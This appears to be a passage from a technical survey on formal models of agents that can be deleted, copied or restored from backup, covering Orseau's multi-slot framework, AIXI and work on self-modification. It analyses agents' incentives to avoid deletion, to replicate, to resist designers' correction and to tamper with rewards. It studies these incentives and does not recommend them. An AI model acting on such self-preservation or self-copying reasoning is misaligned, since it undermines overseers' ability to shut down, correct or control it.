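Orseau and Ring go further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, where the agent begins as a string of bits of limited length and the environment does all the computing from then on. The environment can alter the string, slow its computation or erase it. The best agent is the starting string with the highest expected value, given what the environment is likely to do to it.

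Orseau and Ring's example uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a block of cells that scores 1 at each step while a pattern called its heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best starting block is the one that avoids them for longest. The block need not learn that it can die, because whoever selects it knows this from their model of the world and can build in the right reactions. Orseau and Ring admit that we know too little about our own world to solve the equation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

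Demski and Garrabrant's survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the problems that arise when an agent is part of its world. Such an agent is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a hypothesis that describes all of it accurately. Martin and colleagues' theorems assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, so they do not apply directly. Knowledge of its own behaviour can also prevent the agent from evaluating an action. If it is certain that it will never jump, it cannot calculate the value of jumping in the usual way, because that requires dividing by the probability that it jumps, which is zero.

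Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop agents that predict both their inputs and their own actions. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. Universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions because part of one agent's description can be reused for the others. These agents therefore expect similar agents to behave similarly, and Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain cooperation between copies. By the same reasoning, an agent could learn from a copy's destruction that it can be destroyed too. If a technician wipes ten servers and the identical programs on them stop, a short description of the world will probably include the eleventh program stopping when its server is wiped.

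This answers much of the anvil problem in principle, but the agents are idealised and have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider a simpler version of AIXI that predicts actions and inputs with a single universal mixture. They prove that some sequences of actions prevent it from learning even an environment that only repeats each action back. They do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence.

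### Agents that read about deletion

A language model is trained on text about deleted programs before it takes its first action, so it doesn't need its own history to learn that deletion is possible. The selection effect doesn't apply to reports of other agents' deletions, because the agent learning from them has not been deleted.

Suppose an agent is deciding whether its risk of deletion is 10% or 1% per step. Surviving 20 steps multiplies the odds of the higher risk by (0.9/0.99)²⁰, or about 0.15. The agent then reads that operators deleted 2 of 20 similar agents in a single step. That result is about 18 times as probable at the higher risk, so the odds are now 2.7 times their starting value. The calculation assumes that the agent faces the same risk as the others and that nobody chose to report this step because of the deletions.

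An agent that hears of other deletions can still take its own survival as evidence of safety, so Theorem 10's lesson applies to it. But those reports can keep its estimate of the risk from falling to zero, which means that Theorem 11's limit no longer applies.

An agent can also get similar evidence from training, without reading anything. A game character may die thousands of times while the learning program, which runs outside the game, keeps a record and adjusts the character's behaviour. Cohen and colleagues point out that much of reinforcement learning assumes an agent can recover from every mistake. The learning program can recover from a character's death because the game restarts, but it can't recover from its own deletion.

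The cliff example applies to deletion almost unchanged. If an agent reads in a manual that a certain command will erase it, when the command would only pause it, and so avoids the command, it will never learn from experience that the manual is wrong.

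## Which future rewards count as its own once an agent can be copied?

Once an agent can be copied, it cannot compute its value unless its designer has specified which copies' rewards to add up, even if it knows exactly when it faces deletion. Orseau wrote two papers about this problem in 2014. *The Multi-Slot Framework* defines the setting and several kinds of agent. Its companion, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, considers those agents in two thought experiments and proves what they would choose.

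Orseau infers an agent's identity from how it plans. In a talk on the two papers, Orseau describes a test in which somebody offers a rational agent a reward for an action that has another consequence, such as a transfer to a different robot body. If the agent turns down a reward it would otherwise take, it regards the recipient as somebody else.

### Slots and copy sets

A slot is a place that can hold one running agent, such as a computer or a robot body. The slots are numbered, and each is either empty or contains an agent's program and memory. Every time step has three stages:

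1. Each agent performs an action.
2. The environment copies and deletes agents.
3. The environment gives each remaining agent an observation, from which the agent reads off its reward.

At the copying stage, every occupied slot has a copy set, the set of slots that receive its contents. Staying counts as a copy from a slot to itself. For an agent in slot 1, the copy set {1} means it stays, {2} means it moves to slot 2, and {1, 2} means it stays and gains a copy in slot 2. An empty copy set means the agent is deleted. No slot can receive two agents. The framework has no pauses or backups, because every agent in an occupied slot acts at every step.

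An agent sees only its own actions and observations. It doesn't see the copy sets, and it doesn't know its slot number unless an observation reveals it. Two copies that receive the same observation therefore have the same history, and neither can tell which slot it is in.

Orseau also bans interaction between agents. What happens to an agent may depend only on its own history, its present action and the numbers of the slots involved, so copies can't talk, trade or compete for a machine. Orseau compares them to agents in parallel universes. The ban avoids the problem that AIXI, because it is not among its own hypotheses, has no correct hypothesis about a world that contains another AIXI.

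### Nine meanings of "its future"

Suppose an agent starts in slot 1, and at the first step the environment copies it into slots 1, 2 and 3, where the rewards are 0.2, 1 and 0.6. Orseau lists nine ways to decide which rewards belong to the agent's future, and says that there are more. Four of them give these results:

| Whose reward counts at step t | Next reward |
|---|---|
| The agent in slot 1 | 0.2 |
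| The agent in the slot numbered with the t-th prime (here slot 2) | 1 |
| All direct copies, weighted equally | 0.6 |
| The copy with the lowest reward | 0.2 |

The other five candidates are:

- the agent in whichever slot the planner occupies now;
- only the first of the copies;
- every agent with exactly the same history, even one with a separate origin;
- every agent that shares an ancestor with the planner;
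- every agent that has at some point performed the actions 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 in a row.

An agent could plan by the rule about prime numbers or the one about action patterns as competently as by the other seven, though both look absurd. Those seven all agree if the agent is in slot 1 and nobody ever copies or moves it, so the ordinary definition of a reward maximiser gives no grounds for choosing among them.

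Orseau develops three of these ideas into full definitions, each with a version of AIMU and a version of AIXI.

### Counting every copy

The copy-centred agent counts the rewards of all its direct copies. Orseau calls it a "contentist", because it identifies with the contents of its memory wherever they happen to be. If an action leads to two copies, a and b, its value is

V = ½(rₐ + γVₐ) + ½(r_b + γV_b)

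where rₐ is the reward that copy a receives next and Vₐ is the value of a's situation after that. With n copies, each has a weight of 1/n. The weights multiply from one copying to the next, so a copy made from one of two copies can have a weight of at most one half of one half.

The weights have to sum to one because the total might otherwise be infinite. Suppose every agent earns 1 per step and the number of agents doubles at every step. If each copy's reward counted in full, the total would be 2 + 4γ + 8γ² + …. At γ = 0.9, each term is 1.8 times the one before, so the total is infinite, and the agent could not compare this plan with another that also led to endless doubling. If the weights sum to one, the weighted average of the copies' rewards is 1 at every step, and the agent's value is 10, the same as if it had never been copied.

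In the talk, Orseau gives two interpretations of the equal weights. The agent may care about all its direct copies equally, or it may predict that it will become one of them without knowing which. The arithmetic is the same either way, but only the second interpretation explains why the weights sum to one, because probabilities must. Somebody who cares about two people needn't care half as much about each.

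Under either interpretation, the copy-centred agent treats copying like a coin toss. Orseau describes an environment that duplicates every agent at every step and shows a 0 to one copy and a 1 to the other. After 20 steps there are about a million agents, and together they have seen every possible sequence of 20 zeros and ones. Orseau proves that for any ordinary deterministic environment with these two observations, exactly one of the agents has a history that fits it. For example, one agent's observations might match a series of chess games. If the environment tossed a fair coin instead of copying the agent, any particular long sequence would probably never occur. Yet the copy-centred agent gives both environments the same value, because a weight of one half per copy has the same effect on the sum as a probability of one half.

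The printed formula has a flaw when copying is random, because it counts each slot's chance of receiving a copy twice. It divides that chance by the total of the chances over all slots to get the slot's weight, then multiplies by the same chance again. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the environment puts the agent in slot 1 or slot 2, and the agent earns 1 either way. There is always exactly one agent, so the value should be 1, but the formula gives ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½. Setting equal weights within each possible outcome and then averaging over the outcomes could repair this, since it gives 1. Neither of Orseau's experiments involves random copying, so the flaw doesn't affect them.

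### Counting one slot

A slot-centred agent, or "locationist" in Orseau's terms, counts only the rewards that arrive in one slot. In the static version, this slot is fixed from the start. Orseau compares it to a bank account whose balance the agent wants to maximise while ignoring all other accounts. The agent's copies also care about that slot, wherever they are. The definition also requires the agent to have stayed in the slot without a break, so rewards earned after leaving and returning do not count. Without this condition, the agent would have to predict what other agents might do in its slot while it was away, which the ban on interaction was meant to avoid.

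The dynamic version cares about whichever slot it is in now. It has to estimate which one that is by comparing how probable its history would be in each slot. If the environment is deterministic and four agents share the same history, each of their slots has a probability of one quarter.

Because of this uncertainty, the dynamic agent and its successor can prefer different actions. Suppose the agent knows that it is in slot 1, and the environment is about to copy it into slots 1 and 2 and show both copies the same thing. Each copy will then choose between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 in slot 1 and 0 in slot 2, and the second gives 0.6 in either slot. The present agent cares only about slot 1, so it wants its successor there to choose the first action. But the successor won't know which slot it is in, so it will value the first action at 0.5 and choose the second.

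Orseau requires the agent to plan for what its successor will actually do, so the agent must expect a reward of 0.6. If it could prevent the copying, its successor would know it was in slot 1 and would take the reward of 1. At γ = 0.9, preventing the copying is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the agent now. The second copy takes no reward from slot 1 and does harm only by leaving the successor unsure which slot it is in.

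### Moving to another slot

In the first experiment, the agent chooses at each step between staying where it is for a reward of R′ and moving to the next slot for a reward of R. When it moves, the environment immediately empties the old slot, so there is never more than one agent. R is positive and R′ is not negative.

The copy-centred AIMU always has exactly one direct copy, with a weight of 1. After either action, it faces the same choice again from a different slot, so its future has the same value V. Moving is worth R + γV and staying is worth R′ + γV, so it moves whenever R exceeds R′.

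Both slot-centred versions of AIMU stay whenever R′ is above zero. Once such an agent leaves its slot, it receives no more reward there, so moving is worth 0 to it however large R is. It would therefore give up as much reward to avoid being moved as to avoid being deleted. A copy-centred agent would give up nothing to avoid a move, provided that the new slot gave as much reward as the old one.

Ordinary AIXI has no concept of slots, but it receives the same kind of history as the other agents, so Orseau can still work out what it does. In its history, one action has always brought R and the other R′, as in a simple environment with no slots. Orseau proves that, for any margin, there is a history after which AIXI picks the action with the higher reward if the two rewards differ by more than that margin. The proof separates the programs that will always make the same predictions as the simple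 environment from those that could eventually differ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the second group can add at most its weight times 1/(1−γ) to the value of an action. At γ = 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, AIXI picks the action with the higher reward once the second group has less than 1% of the weight of the first, which can happen after a long enough history.

### Copying first and deleting one step later

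In the second experiment, copying leaves one agent in the next slot, as moving does, but two agents exist for one step. If the agent stays, it receives R′. If it copies itself, the new agent in the next slot receives R and the original receives 0. At the following step, the environment deletes the original, whatever the original does, and the new agent faces the same choice the original had.

Because the choice is the same every time, it is enough to compare always staying with always copying. Always staying is worth R′/(1−γ). Under constant copying, the original has half the weight and contributes nothing, and the new agent has the other half, receives R and goes on copying. The value V of always copying therefore satisfies

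V = ½(R + γV) + ½ × 0

Collecting the terms in V gives V(1 − γ/2) = R/2, and hence V = R/(2−γ). The copy-centred agent copies only if R/(2−γ) is greater than R′/(1−γ), that is, if

R > R′(2−γ)/(1−γ)

(Orseau's proof contains a slip at this point, where it gives the weights of one half to the staying action and the reward R to the copy in the old slot. The experiment's definition has them the other way round, and the result is correct.)

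| Discount factor γ | Always copying, if R = 1 | Always staying, if R′ = 1 | R must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2R′ |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 | 3R′ |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 10 | 11R′ |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 | 101R′ |

An agent needs only slightly more than R′ to accept a move. A more patient agent is more reluctant to copy, because half of the weight goes to an agent with no future and a patient agent values future rewards more. If R′ is 1 per step and γ is 0.9, staying is worth 10, of which 9 comes from later steps. If the agent copies once and then stays put, the new agent receives R followed by a future worth 9, but this total has a weight of only one half. Copying is therefore better than staying only if ½(R + 9) exceeds 10, which requires R to be above 11.

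Each further copying halves the weight again, so after ten in a row the surviving agent has less than a thousandth of the original weight. Even a very patient agent therefore cannot get more than R in total from copying for ever. Copying for ever is worth the same to the agent as facing a 50% risk of death at every step and receiving R for each step it survives. If no reward can exceed 1, an agent with γ = 0.99 refuses to copy whenever it can earn 0.01 per step by staying.

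Orseau attributes the higher threshold for R to the brief existence of a second agent with very low value, but the overlap alone would not raise it. A longer overlap lowers the threshold, because the original loses less. Suppose R′ is 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent copies once. The original earns 1 per step for ten steps, including the copying step, before the environment deletes it. These ten rewards are worth about 6.5, and R has to exceed only about 4.5. If the original is never deleted, R has to exceed only 1, as in the case of a move.

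The reward needed to make the agent copy itself also depends on averaging its copies' rewards. If the agent added them instead, the original would contribute 0 without reducing the new agent's weight. Always copying would then be worth R/(1−γ), and the agent would copy whenever R exceeded R′. This sum is finite because only one agent at a time has any future, but adding fails when the number of agents grows quickly. The same choice between adding and averaging arises for any agent that could copy itself.

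Slot-centred AIMU agents refuse to copy themselves as long as R′ is above zero, however much reward the new agent would earn. They count only rewards in their own slot, where copying brings a reward of 0 and then deletion.

### How much depends on equal weights

Orseau says openly that the choice of equal weights is arbitrary. If we give the new agent a weight of p and the original 1−p, the condition for copying becomes

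R > R′(1/p − γ)/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.9, R has to exceed 91R′ when p is 0.1, 11R′ when p is 0.5, 2.1R′ when p is 0.9, and 1.1R′ when p is 0.99. When p is 1, the threshold is the same as for a move.

If an agent that knew about the coming deletion put all the weight on the copy that will survive, its own deletion could never count against a plan as long as one copy went on running somewhere. The weights would then describe which agents had good prospects rather than which agents it identified with. Equal weights avoid this, but they make the agent treat copying followed by deletion as a very large loss, even though many operators would regard the procedure as a slow way to move a program.

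### Learners that never meet the deleted copy

In the second experiment, ordinary AIXI again goes by the rewards and ignores the copying. With a suitable history, it copies if R exceeds R′ by any chosen margin, however small. If R is 1, R′ is 0.3 and γ is 0.9, then after enough experience AIXI values always copying at about 10 and always staying at about 3, so it copies. The copy-centred AIMU values always copying at only 0.91, so it stays.

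The difference comes from the selection effect that makes a long-lived AIXI underestimate its risk of death. After ten copyings, ten agents have received 0 and disappeared, and one has received R ten times. Only that one still has a choice to make, and its history contains no failures. As Orseau puts it, AIXI "never expects to be deleted". Each time, an agent does receive evidence against the prediction, a reward of 0, but that agent has only one step left. The surviving agent's prediction was correct every time, so whether AIXI has made a mistake depends on whether the deleted agents' rewards were part of its future.

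Orseau expects the copy-centred and slot-centred learners to behave much like AIXI if they start with all computable environments as hypotheses, because nothing they observe shows that copies exist. To give them that knowledge, he limits their hypotheses to environments that work like the second experiment but may number the slots in any computable way. The copy-centred learner then behaves exactly like the copy-centred AIMU, because its value doesn't depend on how the slots are numbered.

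The static slot-centred learner values rewards in slot 1, but it doesn't know which action will keep it there. In some of its hypotheses, the rewarded agent stays in slot 1 after copying, and in others it ends up elsewhere. Orseau considers the case where copying and not copying give the same reward. If somebody forces the learner to follow a fixed computable policy for long enough from the start, it will keep following that policy forever after the forcing stops, whether the policy is always to copy or never to copy.

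The learner counts only hypotheses in which it has been in slot 1 all along. As it follows its habit, it gradually rules out hypotheses in which the habit would take it out of slot 1. But it has never tested any other behaviour, so hypotheses in which breaking the habit takes it out of slot 1 keep their weight. Suppose one of these has a weight of 0.01, while those in which the habit will later take it out of slot 1 have shrunk to a total of 0.005. With rewards of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, breaking the habit loses at least 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and gains at most 0.005 × 10 = 0.05, so the learner keeps following the habit.

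If the learner has copied itself at every step, the survivor is in slot 1,001 after a thousand copyings, but it still plans as though it were in slot 1. The theorem covers only equal rewards, so it doesn't establish how large a bonus would be needed to change this behaviour.

Orseau's talk presents the same ideas as a puzzle about people. While you sleep in a grey room, an automated process duplicates you, then moves the left copy to a blue room and the right copy to a red one. In the morning, the copy in the blue room receives $100,000, and somebody painlessly kills the copy in the red room. Would you accept this deal?

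In a second version, somebody has already forced you through the procedure on 1,000 nights without payment, and you have woken up in the blue room every time. Would you accept now? Would you still accept if you learned that on night 1,001 the left copy will go to the red room and the right copy to the blue one?

A copy-centred person would accept only if $100,000 were worth more to them than the rest of their life, since they would be weighing half of a richer life against the whole of their present one. The thousand mornings would not change this, because anybody able to consider the offer must have woken up in the blue room each time, while a thousand others woke up in the red room. The rooms having changed places would not matter either. Somebody who reasoned like AIXI, from their own mornings alone, would expect the blue room again and take the money. A person who had come to think of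 themselves as the left copy might accept on the thousandth night and refuse on the next.

### Copies that interact

Real copies of a program would often share servers, money and tasks, so the ban on interaction is a serious limitation. The ban stems from the grain of truth problem. Bayesian agents can learn to predict one another if each initially assigns some probability to the policy the other follows. But it is hard to find a large set of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

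Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. They start with the set of policies that cooperate until a certain step, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. An agent that expects its opponent to follow one of these policies always has a best response in the set. But if tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added, the best response may fall outside the set.

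Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could ask the oracle which of two outputs the program is more likely to produce, then produce the other, contradicting the answer. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random, with equal odds. Leike and colleagues use the oracle to construct a set that contains all computable policies and the best responses to beliefs about the set. Wyeth and Hutter consider the version of AIXI built on such oracles an excellent way to place an agent inside its world, though it still needs unlimited computing power.

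Even if an agent can predict its copy, how it should act towards that copy depends on whose rewards it counts. Suppose two copies play a single prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player 0. Before the copying, a copy-centred agent would average over both players and want them to cooperate, because that gives 3, compared with 2.5 if only one defects and 1 if both do. Once each copy knows which one it is, it counts only the rewards of its own direct copies, not the other player's, so defecting earns it more whatever the other does.

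Classical game theory recommends defection because one player's choice has no causal effect on the other's. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues study would cooperate instead, because they expect similar agents to behave similarly. Each takes its own choice as evidence of its twin's, so it compares a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection. It doesn't need to count the twin's reward as its own.

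Orseau's framework also copies the whole memory every time. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that developers of current systems can copy only the model's weights (its stored parameters), the weights and the system prompt (its standing instructions), or the entire conversation so far. Only the last matches Orseau's direct copies. An agent that counted only the rewards of direct copies of its present memory would ignore other conversations running on the same model, while one that counted the rewards of everything with a common ancestor might include them all.

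## When would an agent make copies of itself, and does a backup make deletion acceptable?

An agent that counts its copies' rewards needs a rule for combining them. Orseau's copy-centred agent takes a weighted average, but a designer could instead choose a sum, or count only the most successful copy. This choice largely determines whether the agent gains by copying itself.

### Adding, averaging and taking the best

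Suppose the agent that earns 1 per step, with γ = 0.9 and a future worth 10, can immediately turn itself into two agents without using up any reward. The two might each earn 1 per step, or have to share a single reward of 1 per step. They might also gamble, so that each one's future is independently worth either 0 or 20, with equal probability.

| Rule for combining rewards | One agent | Two that each earn 1 | Two that split 1 | Two that gamble |
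|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Average | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Best copy only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

If an agent sums rewards, a second agent that earns 1 per step is worth as much as the original. A copy that starts at the next step adds 9, the same amount the agent would give up to cancel its own deletion then. A summing agent therefore has as strong a reason to create such a copy as to save itself. An averaging agent gains only from a copy that will earn more than the agent itself does.

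When the amount of work is fixed, as when one robot already delivers every parcel in its district, copies have to split the same total reward. An agent that sums reward across its copies is then indifferent to copying, and won't copy itself if doing so uses up any reward at all. An agent that averages reward across its copies would give up as much as 5 units of reward to avoid being copied.

Many tasks fall between these cases. Suppose one agent earns 1 per step, two together earn 1.5, and three together earn 1.75. Each agent pays 0.3 per step to rent its machine. The totals after rent are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.85, so a summing agent makes one copy. The averages per agent are 0.7, 0.45 and 0.28, so an averaging agent makes none.

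If there is enough work for everyone, a summing agent has no reason to stop. When the number of agents multiplies by k at every step and each earns 1, the value is

1 + kγ + (kγ)² + … = 1/(1−kγ)

which is finite only if kγ is below 1. At γ = 0.9, growth of 5% per step raises the value from 10 to about 18, growth of 10% raises it to 100, and growth of 12% makes it infinite.

The same limit appears in work on branching processes, where each entity can produce several others. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) describes a cloud computing job that takes 0.1 hours and has a 30% chance of setting off two more jobs like it. The expected total time x satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.3 × 2x, so it is 0.25 hours. If the chance rises to 50%, each job sets off one more on average and the expected total is infinite. Hahn and colleagues don't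 discount, so each job must have fewer than one successor on average. Discounting raises that limit to 1/γ. A fixed time limit also keeps the total finite, as in the episodic tasks of *Branching Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where one step can branch into several that each earn their own reward. An agent that doubled at every step of a ten-step episode and earned 1 per copy at each step would collect 1,023 without discounting.

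The effect of deleting a copy depends on which copies the average includes. Suppose the original earns 1 per step and the copy earns 0.4, for an average of 0.7. Orseau fixes the weights when the copying happens, so deleting the copy later would reduce the average to 0.5. If the agent instead averaged over only the copies still running, deleting the copy would raise the average to 1. Such an agent would have a reason to delete any copy that earned less than the average.

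The weights need not be equal either. In an example from *Against Self-Location* (2024), someone makes five copies of a sleeping person and randomly assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. For a year, each copy receives food in proportion to its number. On waking, before learning anything about their size, all five must make the same bet about which number they have. If the aim is the largest total winnings, they should bet on 1, because two of them win. If each copy's winnings count in proportion to its body mass, they should bet on 10 given the same facts, provided that the copy with the 10 has grown to more than twice the mass of a copy with a 1.

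In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) argues more generally that what copies should do depends on how they value one another. For example, suppose the environment tosses a fair coin and makes a second copy only if it lands tails. No agent can tell how the coin landed, and each can buy a ticket that pays 1 after tails. At a price of x, the agents together lose x after heads and gain 2(1−x) after tails, so summing agents buy at any price below 2/3. Averaging agents count the gain after tails as 1−x, so they buy only below 1/2. Whether agents sum or average therefore affects how they behave after copying as well as whether they copy.

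### Several attempts at one task

Counting only the best copy's result makes sense for a task that needs to succeed only once. If two copies each have an independent, even chance of scoring 0 or 20, both score 0 a quarter of the time, so the better score averages 15. It would average only 10 if the copies always succeeded or failed together.

In *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wolfe, Diamond and colleagues (2023) built a learning agent that works this way. They took the idea from mobile wireless networks, where a sender may send duplicates of a data packet because some packets never arrive. Their agent adds up the penalties all its copies incur as they run, but takes the reward for success only from the copy that does best.

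One of their examples offers a steady option, with an average reward of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and a noisy option, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 30. A single agent should choose the steady option. With two copies, the better of the two results averages about 11 if both choose the steady option, 20 if they choose one each, and 22 if both choose the noisy one. This is because the better of two independent draws from the same bell curve beats the mean by about 0.56 standard deviations on average, which adds 17 to the noisy option's 5. A second copy therefore raises the expected reward from 10 to about 22, and is worth making if doing so uses up less than 12 of that reward. Both copies then take a risk that a single agent would avoid.

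Copies sometimes do better by making different choices. In a second example, a safe option always gives a reward of 100, while a risky one averages 70 but occasionally gives a very high reward. Two copies do best by taking one option each, which is worth 116, compared with 100 if both take the safe option and 104 if both take the risky one.

Wolfe and colleagues then tested the agent on a grid with three bridges. Bridge A is short and narrow, bridge B is long and wide, and bridge C is in between. Noise sometimes pushes a copy sideways, and a copy that falls off has failed. At the start, the agent chooses how many copies to send (up to three) and which bridges they will take.

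When only one copy could use each bridge, the agent sent a single copy if there was no noise. It generally sent more as noise increased and fewer as the penalty per step increased. When both were very high, it sent only one, because even three copies could not cross reliably. When several copies could use the same bridge, it usually sent three, often over the short bridge, since one copy falling did not make another more likely to fall.

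In the last experiment, one randomly chosen bridge was broken in each episode, and every copy on it failed. The agent now spread its copies over at least two bridges. If crossing an intact bridge were certain, putting two copies on the same bridge would succeed two-thirds of the time, while putting them on different bridges would always succeed. By the same logic, an agent that wants at least one copy to survive should put its copies where no single fault or decision can remove them all.

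Once one copy has succeeded, the others can add only drawbacks, so an agent that cares about the best result among its copies has a reason to let someone delete the others. This holds only if the copies also care about the best result rather than their own.

### Helpers and rivals

An agent that counts only its own rewards may still make copies if they work on its behalf. Hutter's one-line guess about whether AIXI would replicate itself was "likely yes". AIXI's value has no term for a copy's reward, so a copy is useful to AIXI only if it raises AIXI's own reward. Suppose a copy that starts at the next step would raise the original's reward from 1 to 1.5 per step, but running it would reduce that reward by 0.2 per step. At γ = 0.9, the net gain of 0.3 per step makes the copy worth 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 to the original.

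Whether the original benefits can depend on rules outside either program. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulate 16 providers of route planning and 16 exact copies of their planning skill. They run the same 64 tasks under three sets of economic rules:

- The copy is a new supplier, which owns its skill and keeps its pay.
- The original owner licenses the skill to a temporary worker and receives the pay.
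- The copy is a successor, which shares its lineage's duties and keeps the pay for the tasks it performs.

The planners found the same paths and finished at the same times under all three rules. A provider that cared only about its own account would gain from the copy's work under the licence, but under the other two rules it would gain nothing directly and might lose work to the copy. The simulation doesn't test how providers would respond to these incentives.

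A copy that makes its own choices may not help the original. Copies of Orseau's static slot-centred agent all serve the same slot, but copies of the dynamic version each serve their own, so they will compete if only one machine earns a reward. If the agent in that machine expects its copy to have an even chance of taking over the machine from the next step, it loses 4.5 by making the copy, which is half of the 9 it would otherwise expect from then on.

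Armstrong explains this difference with the example of two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They share a slogan but support opposite sides. Selfish copies likewise have preferences with the same wording but disagree about which outcomes are better.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, consider copying by mistake. A network transfer might fail to delete the original, or two parts of a system that run the same code might lose contact and become separate agents. They call an agent self-interested if its reward is calculated only from inputs private to its own body or machine. Their theorem states that if somebody accidentally clones such an agent, neither clone can perfectly control the other. They sketch a proof based on the fact that both clones want the same scarce resource for themselves and neither has agreed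 to give way.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because perfect control over another agent is rare anyway. Brcic and Yampolskiy allow that one clone might gain control in some circumstances, and without a scarce resource the two could ignore each other. Their proposed remedy is more useful. Both clones calculate identical rewards from the same shared information, so neither can gain at the other's expense. An agent could also extend its concern to any new clone, but it would have to recognise real clones and might accept an impostor.

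An agent that copies itself deliberately can prepare for the conflict. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, notes that if A creates B and C and cares about them equally, A usually does best if B and C also care equally about each other. This applies to the copy-centred agent in the prisoner's dilemma, which wants its two copies to cooperate for 3 each but expects them to defect for 1 each. It would give up as much as 2 in average reward per round to make each copy count the other's reward as well as its own.

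### Do copies keep the original's goals?

Omohundro argued that a rational agent would protect its goals from change, because a future version with different goals would do less for the present ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that this depends on how the agent evaluates its future. Their agents can rewrite the policy or utility function that they will use at the next step, and come in three types:

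- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. It does best to adopt one that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1, which makes its future worth 1/(1−γ) whatever happens.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as though its policy would not change. It is indifferent to changing its policy, and may damage itself by accident.
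- A realistic agent predicts how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its present utility function. If it starts with an optimal policy, every change it actually makes leaves it acting optimally by its original goal.

For example, a chess program might find a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1. A hedonistic agent would use the bug. It might then care only about surviving to keep that score, or it might not care about shutdown at all. A realistic agent would leave its utility alone because changing it would give its later self no reason to win.

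The earlier paper *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain would change neither its utility function nor its discounting. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers realistic agents that break ties arbitrarily. The theorem doesn't rule out tampering with inputs, so a realistic reward maximiser could keep its goal and still feed itself rewards. It would also have a reason to resist its designers if they tried to correct a badly specified goal.

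A realistic agent would apply the same test to a copy, choosing the copy's goal by how well it serves the original's. But the theorem assumes a single line of successors, and with two agents an exact copy of the goal can fail the test. If the goal is "maximise my reward", the copy will maximise its own reward, not the original's. An agent that counts only the rewards in slot 1 does better to give its copy the goal "maximise the reward in slot 1", so preserving the goal may require changing the code.

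### What a backup saves

A backup reduces the loss from deletion if the agent counts the restored program's rewards as its own. Whether the two are the same individual is a separate question. Suppose that operators delete the agent now and start its backup after d steps with probability p, and otherwise never. Its rewards then begin again with a weight of γᵈ, so its future is worth pγᵈ/(1−γ) instead of 1/(1−γ), and the loss is

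(1 − pγᵈ)/(1−γ)

| Discount factor γ | Value without deletion | Loss if restart is certain after 1 step | Loss if restart is certain after 50 steps | Loss if restart after 50 steps has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 9.95 | 9.95 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 | 48.8 | 143.9 |

At γ = 0.99, an agent with a 90% chance of restarting after 50 steps loses about 46 out of 100. The delay accounts for 39.5 of this, and the 10% chance of never restarting accounts for the other 6. As with a pause, a more patient agent loses a smaller share of its future reward to the delay, so most of a very patient agent's loss comes from the chance of never restarting.

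Operators could make up for the loss by giving the restored agent work with higher rewards. With these figures, an agent with γ = 0.99 would accept deletion if it expected to receive at least 1.84 per step after the restart, since 1.84 × 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰ is about 1.

The calculation assumes that discounting follows clock time. If discounting instead counts only the steps on which the agent runs, the first reward after the restart has the same weight as the reward the agent would have received without the deletion. The future is then worth p/(1−γ), whatever d is, and the loss is (1−p)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.9, this is 10 instead of 46, and at p = 1 the agent loses nothing even if the restart comes a century later. The delay could still matter indirectly, for example because the company holding the backup might go bankrupt or somebody else might finish the agent's work in the meantime.

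An old backup also lacks whatever the agent has learned since. Suppose the agent's latest 20 steps taught it to earn 1 per step instead of 0.8, and the restored version takes 20 steps to relearn this. Even if the restart is immediate and certain, the agent loses 0.2 per step for 20 steps, a discounted total of about 3.6 at γ = 0.99. Rewards it had already received don't count towards the loss.

Having a backup can be better than having a second running copy. The earlier agent, with γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 per step and a 1% risk of deletion per step, has a future worth 16.8. A second running copy with the same risk doubles this to 33.6 for a summing agent. For an agent with Orseau's equal weights, the value stays at 16.8 because it averages two equally risky futures. A backup that always took over without missing a step would raise the value to 20. An averaging agent with no interest in multiplying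 could therefore still want a backup.

Orseau's static slot-centred agent counts only rewards from an unbroken stay in its slot, so a backup that restarts after a gap is worthless to it, even on the same machine.

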